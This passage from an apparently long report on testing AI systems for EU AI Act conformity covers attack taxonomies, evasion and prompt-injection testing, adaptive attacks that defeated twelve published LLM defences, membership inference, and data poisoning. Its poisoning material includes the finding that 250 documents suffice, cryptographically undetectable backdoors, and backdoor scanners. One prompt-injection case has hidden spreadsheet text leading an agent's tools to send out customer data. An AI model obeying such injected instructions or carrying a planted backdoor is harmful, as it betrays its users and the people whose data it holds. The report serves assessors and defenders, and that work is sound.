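Iyer and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks used a language model to collect attacks on language models from 932 papers. They built a taxonomy of 507 attack types, including 106 that they added because no paper in the collection mentioned them. They then drew up a grid of 24 cells, with four rows for the attacker's goals (getting round safety rules, hijacking a system and its tools, stealing information and disrupting service) and six columns for the defences that an attack gets round.

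Three major benchmarks together covered at most six of the 24 cells. HarmBench tests whether jailbreaks produce harmful content. InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test indirect prompt injection against agents and cover the same two cells, neither of which HarmBench covers. Three further benchmarks covered no additional cells. None of the six benchmarks tested attacks that work through a model's internals. They also didn't test attacks that disrupt service, although published attacks of this kind have made models produce 46 times as much text or respond 100 times more slowly.

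The 25% figure gives every cell equal weight. Weighting cells by the number of attack types they contain raises coverage to about 80%, because researchers have mostly studied the same attacks that benchmarks test. But 80% is too high, because a cell counts as covered even if a benchmark tests very little of it. HarmBench, for example, has only 18 attack methods for a row with 377 types. Weighting by the number of attack types also treats a popular research subject as an important threat.

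The grid leaves out poisoning and other attacks during training. Two people who classified the same 115 attacks put them in the same cell 86% of the time, so even careful assessors will sometimes classify the same attack differently. The audit also counts two benchmarks as covering the theft of information through planted documents, although its own taxonomy lists no attack in that cell.

Another gap affects the CV tool, where an applicant's hidden instruction arrives in a document and changes what the model writes without making it take any action. The closest cell in the grid seems to be getting round safety rules by indirect injection, but the taxonomy has no attack there and none of the six benchmarks covers it. A provider could do well on all six and learn almost nothing about the first row of its own plan.

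Chang and colleagues looked more closely at prompt injection, which they describe using nine features. These include whether the instruction is visible or hidden, whether it concerns the same subject as the user's request, and whether it adds an action or only changes the content of an answer. They then checked nine benchmarks for every possible pair of options from different features. Of the 144 pairs, 19 (13%) were missing from all nine benchmarks, including 15 of the 36 pairs that combine two less common options.

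A large benchmark can still cover few kinds of attack. One contains 208,095 different attacks from a public competition, but every one targets an email assistant in one of four scenarios. Most benchmarks concentrate on single, visible, plainly worded instructions that take effect immediately. Hidden instructions appear mainly in benchmarks designed to study them.

A small experiment suggests that the missing combinations matter. Chang and colleagues took 40 cases from AgentDojo, none of which succeeded against a recent model. They rewrote each so that the instruction applied only under a certain condition, stayed on the user's subject and changed only the content of the answer or action. Seven of the rewritten cases succeeded. The number rose to eight with one defence in place and fell to one with the best defence.

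These numbers are too small to rank the defences. The researchers had also chosen the model partly because it resisted all the original cases, so almost any change could only make it look worse. But the experiment shows that a model can resist every case in one set and still fail when the features are combined differently. The result is directly relevant to the CV tool because an applicant's hidden instruction also concerns the user's subject and changes only the content of the answer.

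The two audits support the recommendation that a provider using a benchmark should mark on its plan which attacks the benchmark covers and find other evidence for the rest. They don't prove that a taxonomy leads to safer products, since nobody compared providers that used one with providers that did not.

### Do taxonomies lag behind attackers?

Attackers can use new methods before a taxonomy includes them. Work on ISO/IEC 27090 began in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, as ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090* post points out, and took four years. The section on agents in Vassilev and colleagues is less than a page long. An assessor who relied only on these documents would have little guidance on the attacks on AI agents that researchers now report every few weeks.

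The delay is more serious if many new attacks are of a new type. Iyer and colleagues estimate that only about 18% of newly reported attacks extend their taxonomy, while the rest fit an existing type. The true share of new types may be higher, because their software was more likely to miss obscure attacks and some of their types are so broad that almost anything fits. A single type for altered images contains 126 different attacks. Among attacks that disrupt service, which none of the benchmarks tests, the share that extends the taxonomy is about a third.

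A taxonomy stays useful for longer if it sorts attacks by their properties than if it lists them by name, because any future attack will have a goal and require some kind of access. In 2022, an assessor who had never heard of prompt injection could have asked what an applicant might achieve by controlling the text of a CV, and would have had a reason to test it. The five attacks named in the AI Act would have led to that question less directly.

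To look for attacks that nobody has imagined yet, a provider can set aside part of its testing time, perhaps a fifth, for people who attack the system however they like, without following the plan. The draft European standard has a clause on "composite and red-team testing", which may require something similar. If these testers find an attack that fits no class, the provider should add a class instead of forcing the attack into an existing one.

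Publishing a taxonomy may also help providers prepare for the test instead of for attackers. Partly for this reason, Maple and colleagues publish their attack categories but keep the exact attacks secret. An assessor could likewise tell the provider that it will test the system with instructions hidden in CVs, but not which instructions it will use or where it will hide them.

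## How can a finished system be tested against evasion, prompt injection and data extraction?

A tester attacks the finished system within the limits of the test plan and counts how often the attack works. Any success proves that the system has a weakness. If every attempt fails, the tester has shown only that they couldn't find a weakness with the time and access available, so a good score is weak evidence of security if the attack was weak. For evasion, a mathematical method can also rule out every attack within a narrow class.

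### How an evasion test works

The tester first defines a threat model. For an image classifier, the attacker might have a copy of the model, be able to alter the image file and aim to cause any wrong answer.

The tester then limits how much the attacker may change, because an attacker who could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog would always succeed. The most common limit for small images, written as ε = 8/255, allows each colour value of each pixel to change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A person would hardly notice such a change.

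Within that limit, the tester searches for the most harmful change. Trying every change is impossible, because an image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values and the number of permitted versions has more than 3,700 digits. A tester with access to the model's parameters can instead calculate the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each colour value pushes the model towards a mistake. The tester changes the values slightly in the most harmful direction, recalculates the gradient and repeats.

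The tester reports clean accuracy, the share of images the model gets right without an attack, and robust accuracy, the share it gets right whatever the attacker does within the limit:

robust accuracy = (1/n) × Σ 1[ f(x<sub>i</sub> + δ) = y<sub>i</sub> for every change δ within ε ]

Here n is the number of test images, f is the model, x<sub>i</sub> is an image and y<sub>i</sub> is its correct label. The bracket equals 1 if the model labels the image correctly under every permitted change, and 0 otherwise.

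Suppose a model gets 190 of 200 images right, a clean accuracy of 95%. A first attack alters 70 of the 190 so that the model gets them wrong, which leaves 120 and a robust accuracy of 60%. A second attack succeeds on only 60 images, but the first attack had failed on 25 of them. The tester should count an image as lost if either attack succeeds, so robust accuracy falls to 95 out of 200, or 47.5%, though the model hasn't changed. A third attack might lower the figure again, so any measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true one.

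### Why weak attacks flatter a system

Every harmful change that the search misses makes the system look safer than it is. Some defences unintentionally cause such misses, because they hamper the search without making the model any safer. Gradient masking, for example, makes the gradient useless to an attack that follows it. The harmful changes still exist, and an attacker can find them by other means.

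*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) offers two ways to notice this. First, a robust model should not lose much accuracy when the tester switches to a stronger attack. Second, if the tester lets every colour value move by half the scale, the attacker can turn any picture into a plain grey square, which no model can recognise. Accuracy should then drop to zero, and if it doesn't, the search is at fault.

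Many researchers now use AutoAttack, a package of four attacks with fixed settings. Three use the model's gradients, and one needs only its outputs. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that when AutoAttack's developers re-tested more than 50 defended models, robust accuracy fell in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

A fixed package of attacks can also miss weaknesses. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports that when a defence uses randomness, AutoAttack gives an easily missed warning and suggests a special version for such defences. However, that version contains only gradient attacks, which masking can defeat. An assessor should therefore ask for the full test log as well as the score.

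The remedy is an adaptive attack, which the tester designs with knowledge of the defence. A well-known checklist for such tests, summarised in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), also calls for a diverse set of attacks and a check that running each search longer would not improve the result. According to RobustBench, the public ranking of robust image models, adaptive tests take a lot of time and by definition cannot be standardised. This matters for a conformity assessment, where two assessors should reach similar results. A sensible assessment would first run a fixed package of attacks to make products comparable, then an adaptive attack with a stated number of working hours to show how far to trust the first score.

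### Twelve language-model defences, tested again

The difference can be large for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, kept each paper's test set-up where it could, but replaced the fixed list of attacks with searches that adjusted to the defence. It also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

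| Kind of defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- |
| Extra instructions that remind the model of its task | Above 95% for all three defences |
| Training the model on known attacks | 96% to 100% for all three |
| A separate filter that checks inputs or outputs | Above 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
| A hidden check that the attacker is assumed not to know | One bypassed in every case; the other 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

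For one of the trained models, the reported attack success rate was 2% on a standard set of attacks, but the adaptive search reached 96% on the same kind of task. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded 100% of the time. A provider that tests its product only with automated attacks will therefore probably miss some vulnerabilities.

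These are worst-case figures. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker ample computing power, and in the tests of filters the search also had access to the filter's confidence scores. A job applicant using tips from the internet has neither advantage. The percentages cannot be used to rank the defences, because the test cases differed between them. Filters may still be worth having, since they stop unsophisticated attackers, but a provider cannot cite a defence's published score as evidence that its own product is secure.

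### The best scores on a standard image test

The most common benchmark for evasion is CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as aircraft and frogs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the record-holding model as of July had a clean accuracy (without an attack) of 93.6% and a robust accuracy (under attack) of 75.28% at ε = 8/255. After years of research, the best model still misclassifies about a quarter of these pictures under attack.

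That record comes from AutoAttack. The record-holding model uses a defence called MeanSparse, and *MeanSparse* (2024) also describes an adaptive attack on that defence. The adaptive attack was stronger than the ordinary one, but the defence seems to have kept most of its benefit. However, the defence's developers ran this experiment themselves, on a much smaller model. An independent adaptive attack on the record-holding model might well lower its score.

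A model probably can't get a perfect score, because some attacked pictures no longer match their labels. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates that people would classify about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. By that estimate, a law requiring 100% accuracy would hold models to a higher standard than people can meet.

Robust models are considerably less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered pictures. The best ordinary model gets 99.5% of them right, about 6 points more than the record-holding robust model. On ImageNet, a collection of larger and more varied photographs, Bunzel compared 30 robust models with ordinary models of the same design and found the robust ones 8.5 points less accurate on average. Papers on robust models rarely report this comparison, though it would be useful in a product's technical documentation.

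### One model, different verdicts

The test result also depends on how the attacker's changes are limited. The 8-step limit allows a slight change to every pixel. If the limit is on the total change instead, the attacker can alter a few pixels a lot. A model trained to withstand one kind of change may be weak against the other.

Talluri tested ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench under several such limits. Average robust accuracy across the limits was 12.3 points lower than under the usual single limit, and accuracy under the worst of them was 23.5 points lower. One of the models scores about 71% on the usual test. If it lost the average 23.5 points, it could pass a 60% threshold in one laboratory and fail it in another, depending on the limits each used, even if both tested carefully. Talluri concludes that the lack of test methods in the AI Act is itself a risk.

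The exact figures deserve some caution because they come from one independent researcher's own software and cover only small images. Part of the drop also depends on the sizes chosen for the other limits, because nobody can say which total change is "equal" to 8 steps per value. The direction of the result is more convincing because earlier work supports it. Talluri cites a 2023 study of 16 models and nine types of attack, in which the worst attack made models less accurate than random guessing even where their averages had improved.

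If providers set their own limit, they can pick the one their model was trained for. The test report should therefore state the limit, explain why it suits the product, and include results for at least one limit not used in training.

### What a certificate guarantees

Randomised smoothing avoids the search. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them and returns the most common answer. If someone alters the original slightly, the noisy copies as a group hardly change, so an answer with a clear majority keeps its majority.

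*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves how large a change the majority can withstand:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>A</sub>) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>B</sub>))

R is the radius of the guarantee and σ is the strength of the noise. The most common answer has probability p<sub>A</sub> and the runner-up has probability p<sub>B</sub>. The function Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If the tester knows only p<sub>A</sub>, the formula becomes R = σ × Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>A</sub>). To compare a change with R, the tester squares the change in each colour value and takes the square root of the sum.

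Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, the noise strength is 0.5 and 90% of the noisy copies get the answer "pedestrian". Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.9) is about 1.28, so R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. No change smaller than 0.64 can alter the answer, whatever method the attacker uses. As *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) explains, nobody can calculate p<sub>A</sub> exactly, so the tester must make a cautious estimate from many noisy copies. The guarantee therefore holds only with high probability.

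A radius of 0.64 is small. Spread evenly over a 32-by-32 image, it allows each colour value to move by about 3 steps out of 255. Moving every value by 8 steps gives a change of 1.74, well outside the guarantee. A black sticker covering 5 by 5 pixels of a white wall gives a change of 8.7.

*Position* (Cullen, Montague et al., 2025) argues that such certificates can create a false sense of security. They guarantee that the answer will stay the same, but that answer may be wrong. If an attacker has already altered an image, the system may certify the wrong answer with a large radius. The guarantee usually doesn't cover rotating or shifting an image either. An attacker who can see the certificates learns where to look for adversarial examples, so a product should not display them.

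The first objection is weaker in a test than in use, because a tester knows the correct labels and can count only the images that the system both classifies correctly and certifies. Once the product is on the market, nobody knows the correct label in advance, and a certificate for a new image does not show whether someone has tampered with it.

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends certification as a minimum requirement for critical uses and a way to end the cycle of new defences and new attacks. That seems right if the attacker can make only small changes to a file and the provider sells the version it tested. The guarantee covers the system with the noise and the vote, so a company that removed them to save computing time would lose it.

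### Why cameras and uploads need different tests

An attacker who uploads an image file controls every pixel. A clinic that alters X-rays to support false insurance claims has a reason to keep the changes small, because a radiologist may also look at the images. A test that limits the change to each pixel value, for example to 8 steps, suits this case fairly well.

Someone who wants to fool the camera at a pedestrian crossing controls only what is in front of the lens. Distance, angle, rain and the printer's colours all distort a precise pattern, so faint changes may not survive. But the pattern does not have to be faint, because passers-by pay little attention to a poster or a sticker. The standard pixel test is therefore too strict because it assumes control that the attacker lacks, but it is also too lenient because it excludes large visible changes.

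*Lost in Vagueness* supports this reasoning and makes the broader point that the right test depends on the use, the data, the model and where the system runs. It compares two systems that look for disease in medical images, each of which needed its own test. Researchers tested one, which detects kidney cancer, with six attacks at three strengths each. They trained the other, which detects signs of tuberculosis, on X-rays from a Chinese hospital and checked whether it still worked on American ones.

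Uploads may need more than one limit too. In a one-pixel attack, the attacker can change a single pixel to any colour. The 8-step limit rules out such a change, although a person may not notice it. Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, recommend reporting how many queries the attack needed and how visible the change was, along with the success rate. Cruder edits such as cropping and masking need separate tests.

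For the crossing camera, the tester could design patterns on a computer, print the most harmful ones and place them at a test crossing at several distances, in daylight, at dusk and in rain. A plain poster of the same size should serve as a control, because any large object might hide a pedestrian. This would give a rate of missed pedestrians for each condition. Physical tests are slow and cover only a few situations, so the digital search remains useful for finding patterns to print. The digital search would also be the main test if an attacker could get into the video feed.

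### Testing for prompt injection

A prompt injection test has no natural limit like 8 steps, because an attacker can write anything. The tester instead limits the number of attempts and reports the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

A low success rate per attempt can be misleading because an attacker may try many times. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. At a hypothetical rate of 1%, an attacker who tries 50 times has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a text that fails once may fail every time, while a person learns from failures. The tester should therefore run all 50 attempts for each test case and report in how many cases at least one succeeded. A single applicant may get only one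 try, but if 50 applicants each try once, the employer faces about the same risk as from one applicant who tries 50 times.

The test has to cover the whole product, including its tools. Chang and colleagues describe an attack hidden in a spreadsheet. The model only wrote text, but the terminal program that displayed the text interpreted part of it as a command and sent customer data over the internet. A test of the model alone could easily have missed this. A tester can set up a copy of the product with fake accounts and check after each attempted attack whether an email went out or a file changed.

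The tester also has to check whether the system still does its job. Chang and colleagues measured this separately in the experiment with 40 rewritten attacks. Two of the defences each let three attacks through, but the agent completed the user's task in 36 of the 40 cases with one and in only 16 with the other. With the most secure defence, the agent completed only 11 tasks. If a provider reported only the attack success rate, that last system would look best.

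Those attacks were not tailored to each defence. One of the defences, MELON, let through 20% of them, but the adaptive attack by Nasr and colleagues beat it 95% of the time. The models and tasks differed, so the attack design explains only part of the gap. Still, a provider should treat a result from fixed test cases as an optimistic estimate of how well a defence works.

Jailbreak tests, like evasion tests, need a comparison without the attack. Maple and colleagues put the same harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first plainly and then in disguise. Overall, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. It rose by about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models but fell for three of the five larger ones. Those three may be robust, or they may have misunderstood the disguised requests or refused them because they looked odd. A CV tool that rejected everything odd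 would also reject honest applicants with unusual CVs, so the test set should include such CVs.

The tester also needs a way to decide which answers count as unsafe. Most benchmarks use another language model as the judge, but Maple and colleagues found that such judges tend to mark safe answers as unsafe. Nasr and colleagues add that an attack can also fool the judge, and they checked their successful attacks by hand. The CV tool can be tested without a judge, because the tester can submit each CV with and without the hidden instruction and count how often the instruction moves the candidate onto the shortlist.

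### Testing for data extraction

The simplest extraction test is to try to get the system to reveal its hidden instructions. The provider knows the text, so the tester can compare the output with the original.

Testing for membership inference, which reveals whether a particular person's record was in the training data, requires more preparation because the provider has to set aside some records before training. Afterwards, the tester checks whether the attack can distinguish these records from ones the model was trained on. Both groups must come from the same source and period. If all the training records were from 2025 and all the others from 2026, the attack could succeed by using the dates alone, and the result would not show whether the model reveals whose records it was trained on.

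The most obvious score, the share of records that the attack classifies correctly, can hide serious leaks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a cancer clinic's model learned from 1,000 patients and the tester adds 1,000 people whose records it never saw. The attack flags 31 people as patients and is right about 30. It has classified 1,029 of 2,000 records correctly, or 51%, which is barely better than random guessing. Yet it has exposed the diagnoses of 30 people, and the attacker can be nearly certain about each of them.

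A better report gives the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. Here the attack finds 3% of the patients while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. Another attack might find 60% of the patients but also flag 40% of the others. Its overall accuracy would be higher, at 60%, but an attacker could not rely on its result for any one person.

The false-positive rate an attacker can tolerate depends on whom they check. In a town with 1,000 patients and 99,000 other residents, an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 99 people wrongly and 30 correctly. An attacker who checks only a few people they already suspect can rely on a flag much more. To measure a rate this low, the tester needs many records from outside the training data, since 0.1% of 1,000 people is a single person.

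Finding little leakage in a test does not prove that the training data is safe. Nasr and colleagues list membership inference among the fields in which stronger attacks later broke published defences. Only the training method can set a firm limit on leakage. Differential privacy, for example, adds noise during training to restrict how much any one record can influence the model, but a test of the finished system cannot show that the provider applied it correctly.

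A provider that builds on a downloaded model usually has no list of the records the model was trained on, so it can test only for leaks of the data it added itself. It can plant a few invented records in that data, such as a fictional applicant with a random telephone number, and the tester can later try to extract the number from the finished tool. If the number appears, the tool has memorised it, and real applicants' details may be at risk too. The provider has to plant these records before training starts.

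## How can an assessment deal with poisoning, which happens before the system is finished?

An assessor has to look at how the provider made the system, because tests of the finished product cannot rule poisoning out. Useful evidence includes records of where the data and models came from, and experiments in which the provider deliberately poisons a copy of its own system. Scanners find many simple backdoors but miss others. For some kinds of model, researchers have proved mathematically that no practical test can detect a well-made backdoor.

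### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

In an evasion test, the tester can make small changes to the input and see whether the model is getting closer to a mistake. A backdoor may give no such sign until the trigger appears, and there are too many possible triggers to find it by guessing. Many language models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows over 10<sup>22</sup> different five-token triggers.

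In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with known backdoors and searched them for the triggers. Three gradient-based methods found ordinary jailbreaks but never a trigger, so a tester who makes a model misbehave this way still doesn't know whether anyone has tampered with it. A much simpler method tried about 24,000 tokens one by one and found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the trigger among the candidates. An assessor could try every token in a vocabulary, but not every phrase.

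Some poisoned models have no trigger phrase. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studies attacks in which the task itself sets off the behaviour. A model might insert a particular name whenever someone asks it for a short dialogue, and answer every other request normally. To test for this, the assessor would have to guess both the task and the planted content.

### How little poison is enough

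*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a few poisoned documents make a difference in a very large training set. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models received proportionally more text, about 20 tokens per parameter, and the team also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text and ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

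The planted behaviour was harmless. Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model that has learned the backdoor writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The team found the same pattern when it fine-tuned finished models to answer harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the success rate.

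Souly and colleagues did not test whether such a backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In a smaller experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. They also note that complex behaviours, such as making an agent take harmful actions in certain situations, may require more poisoned examples. Their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, is small compared with today's leading models.

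Even so, a provider should no longer argue that an attacker would need to control a large share of its data. The number of records an outsider could have contributed is more relevant. Spot checks offer little protection against so few poisoned documents. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest training set would contain about 155 million documents, and someone who read 10,000 at random would have less than a 2% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones.

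### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company is dishonest and wants to sell applicants a way to get any loan approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount.

The company can do this with a digital signature, a standard cryptographic tool. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature for a message, but anyone can check it. The company builds a signature check into the model, which treats part of each application as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the model approves the loan. Otherwise it decides as a model without the backdoor would. Without the key, the bank has no practical way to find even one application that the two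 models would treat differently.

The proof works for any model. It assumes that the tester has realistic computing power and that there are one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but impractical to reverse. Most modern cryptography also depends on such functions existing. An assessor who can only send queries therefore can't exclude a backdoor planted by a dishonest trainer, however many they send. Training the model further might not help, because Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to build a network that ordinary training leaves unchanged.

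An assessor who can see the weights (the model's parameters) has a better chance of finding this backdoor, because the construction is not designed to hide the signature check. But for two simple types of network with a single hidden layer, the researchers prove that no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored network from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and the training data. The trainer uses the agreed data and algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. These proofs depend on specific mathematical problems being hard to solve, and they do not cover the deep networks in most current products. Access to the weights is therefore valuable, but it does not guarantee that an assessor can detect a backdoor.

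An attacker can plant these backdoors only by altering the model itself, as with the signature check, or the random numbers used in its training. Someone who can only plant documents on the web has less power, and Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoned data would probably leave detectable traces. Kaneko (2026) proves a related limit in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, for attackers who work only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training can teach the model which inputs are triggers, a defender with the weights and the same number of labelled examples can learn this too. However, an assessor has no examples of the trigger before a product goes on sale. The result is more useful after an incident, when investigators have collected some examples and want to block other inputs that contain the trigger.

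A provider can sometimes weaken a backdoor without finding it. Randomised smoothing, for example, can disable a backdoor that depends on a very small change to the input, though a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can build a backdoor that uses a larger change. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a provider can remove some undetectable backdoors, but only if the correct answers to the task have certain mathematical properties.

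### Records of where everything came from

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) divides the evidence for compliance into controls, meaning procedures and documents, and tests of how a system behaves, and treats the two as complementary. For robustness to attacks, however, it lists only red teaming, which could easily miss a backdoor, so poisoning needs controls as well.

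For the CV-screening tool, the provider could record which employer supplied each past application, when it arrived and who could edit it. The provider could also store a cryptographic hash of every data set and model file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. If the hash taken when the data arrived matches the one taken just before training, nobody changed the data in between.

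A matching hash does not show that the data was clean when it was first hashed. If an attacker had added the 200 fake successful applications from the earlier example before then, the hashes would still match. To detect them, the provider would have to compare the data with something the attacker did not control, such as the employer's payroll, which would not list the 200 invented employees.

For a downloaded model, the hash can confirm that the provider has the version its maker published and not an altered copy under a similar name. It does not verify the maker's own training data. The provider should also scan the model file for harmful code that could run when someone opens it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that ordinary security tools deal with such code but cannot find a backdoor in the weights, because the backdoor contains no harmful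 code.

A company that pays someone else to train its model should also control the random numbers used in training, because the best-hidden backdoor in the 2022 proofs depends on them. The company could supply the numbers and require evidence that the trainer used them. In principle, cryptographic methods can prove that someone ran a training algorithm correctly, but they add a lot of work for the trainer.

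Records are least useful for text from the open web. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe a backdoor research programme run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. They consider it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the public data and outside models it uses, but they recommend checking where both came from and monitoring the system in use. They also warn that insiders can poison data more easily than outsiders.

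### Poisoning a copy on purpose

A provider can measure how well its controls work against poisoning by attacking itself. A tester who does not run the controls copies the training data, adds records with a known trigger and gives the copy to the people who normally check the data and train the model. The tester then counts how many planted records the checks removed, tries the trigger on the trained model and checks whether a scan flagged the model. The staff should also receive clean copies without knowing which are which, because otherwise a control that flagged every copy would get a perfect score.

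CEN-CENELEC's draft standard has a clause on "poisoning resistance testing" that may require something like this. The closest published example seems to be Hughes and colleagues' collection of models, which pairs each poisoned model with a clean one trained on the same data without the poison. Their triggers range from the single token "pls" to a writing style typical of young people. But poisoned examples made up 10% of the training data for most of their poisoned models, far more than a careful attacker would need. A provider should also test small doses, such as 25, 100 and 250 poisoned records, to find how many get past its controls and how many it takes for the backdoor to work.

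The staff should not be able to prepare for a particular trigger, so an assessor could choose the trigger and keep it secret until the test is over. In IARPA's programme, research teams submitted detectors, and the evaluators ran them on models the teams had never seen. Reese and colleagues report that detectors often fitted the peculiarities of one round of tests and did worse elsewhere.

The number of trials also matters, because even if the controls catch the poison in all of 20 independent trials, the true miss rate could still be almost 14% (at the 95% confidence level). Twenty trials are affordable for a small fine-tuned model, but not for a large model trained from scratch. Assessors might be able to test a smaller copy instead, because Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents an attack needed hardly changed with model size. That inference is reasonable only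 for the model sizes and simple behaviours they tested.

Passing such a test shows only that the controls catch the kinds of poison the testers thought to plant. The test also creates a poisoned data set and a poisoned model, so the provider has to keep both away from its real product and delete them afterwards.

### Scanning for backdoors

A scanner examines a finished model for signs of a backdoor. Some scanners look for unusual patterns in the weights, and others try to reconstruct the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner that reconstructs triggers by exploiting the fact that language models tend to memorise training examples, especially poisoned ones.

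The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it generate text under 510 different settings. Poisoned models often reproduce some of the poisoned examples they were trained on, including the trigger. The scanner collects recurring phrases and tests how each affects the model. A real trigger tends to make the output much more predictable, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Finally, the scanner adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether the answers change drastically. It doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor.

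Two other recent methods need different kinds of access. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares the changes fine-tuning made to a model's weights with the changes in clean models. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) needs only query access. It feeds a model's answers back to it as new prompts and checks whether a trigger appears.

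| Scanner | What the assessor needs | Backdoors found | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The model's files | 36 of 41 with a fixed response; 5 of 6 that produce insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | The weights, plus clean models for comparison | All 50 in one comparison | 2 of 6 clean models; 0 of 6 after a correction |
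| *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* | Queries only | A trigger in 2.16% of rounds | A false trigger in 0.17% of rounds on clean models |

These figures come from small samples. Even with no false alarms in 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. The two false alarms in the second row came from clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. The learning rate is a routine setting that controls how strongly each example changes the model. The correction fixed that problem, but other differences in training might cause new ones.

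Repeating the query-only method raises the chance of detecting a poisoned model, but also the chance of a false alarm. If every round were independent and the average rates applied to every model, after 142 rounds the assessor would have about a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned model's trigger and a 21% chance of seeing a false trigger in a clean model. In reality, the rates differ a lot between models, and both false triggers came from the same one.

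Scanners also do best on the kinds of backdoor they were designed to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two rival scanners and got lower detection rates than the original papers had claimed, and their own scanner may well do worse when others test it. They concentrate on fixed trigger phrases and acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger. The last step of their scan needs a measure of bad behaviour, and they built two, one for repeated text and one for insecure code. Detecting a backdoor in the CV tool that raised a candidate's score from 60 to 90 would require another measure.

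Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to detect. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the trigger is an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise, such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the poisoned model generated freely was related to the backdoor, so a scanner that relies on leaked examples would have had very few to analyse.

To detect poisoning that has no trigger, Sun and colleagues compare a fine-tuned model with the model it came from. They give both models the same prompts from 141 tasks and pick the three tasks on which the models' predictions differ most. They then look for a phrase that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers to a task and never in the original model's answers. They report few false alarms on clean models, but weaker attacks are harder to detect. For example, the method would miss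 a planted name that appeared in only a third of the answers. It also assumes that the original model is clean.

Clean models can have weaknesses that look like backdoors. For example, if a model learns to recognise cows by the grass around them, any picture of grass works a bit like a trigger. Reese and colleagues found that such accidental weaknesses caused persistent false alarms in backdoor detection. These false alarms are less of a problem for a safety assessment, because an attacker can exploit an accidental weakness too. Reese and colleagues also report that detection became harder as models grew, and that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain it has gone.

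A scan that finds a working trigger is strong evidence of poisoning, because the assessor can try the trigger and see what happens. If the scan finds nothing, that is much weaker evidence that the system has not been poisoned. Microsoft recommends its scanner as one of several defences.

### Training many models and letting them vote

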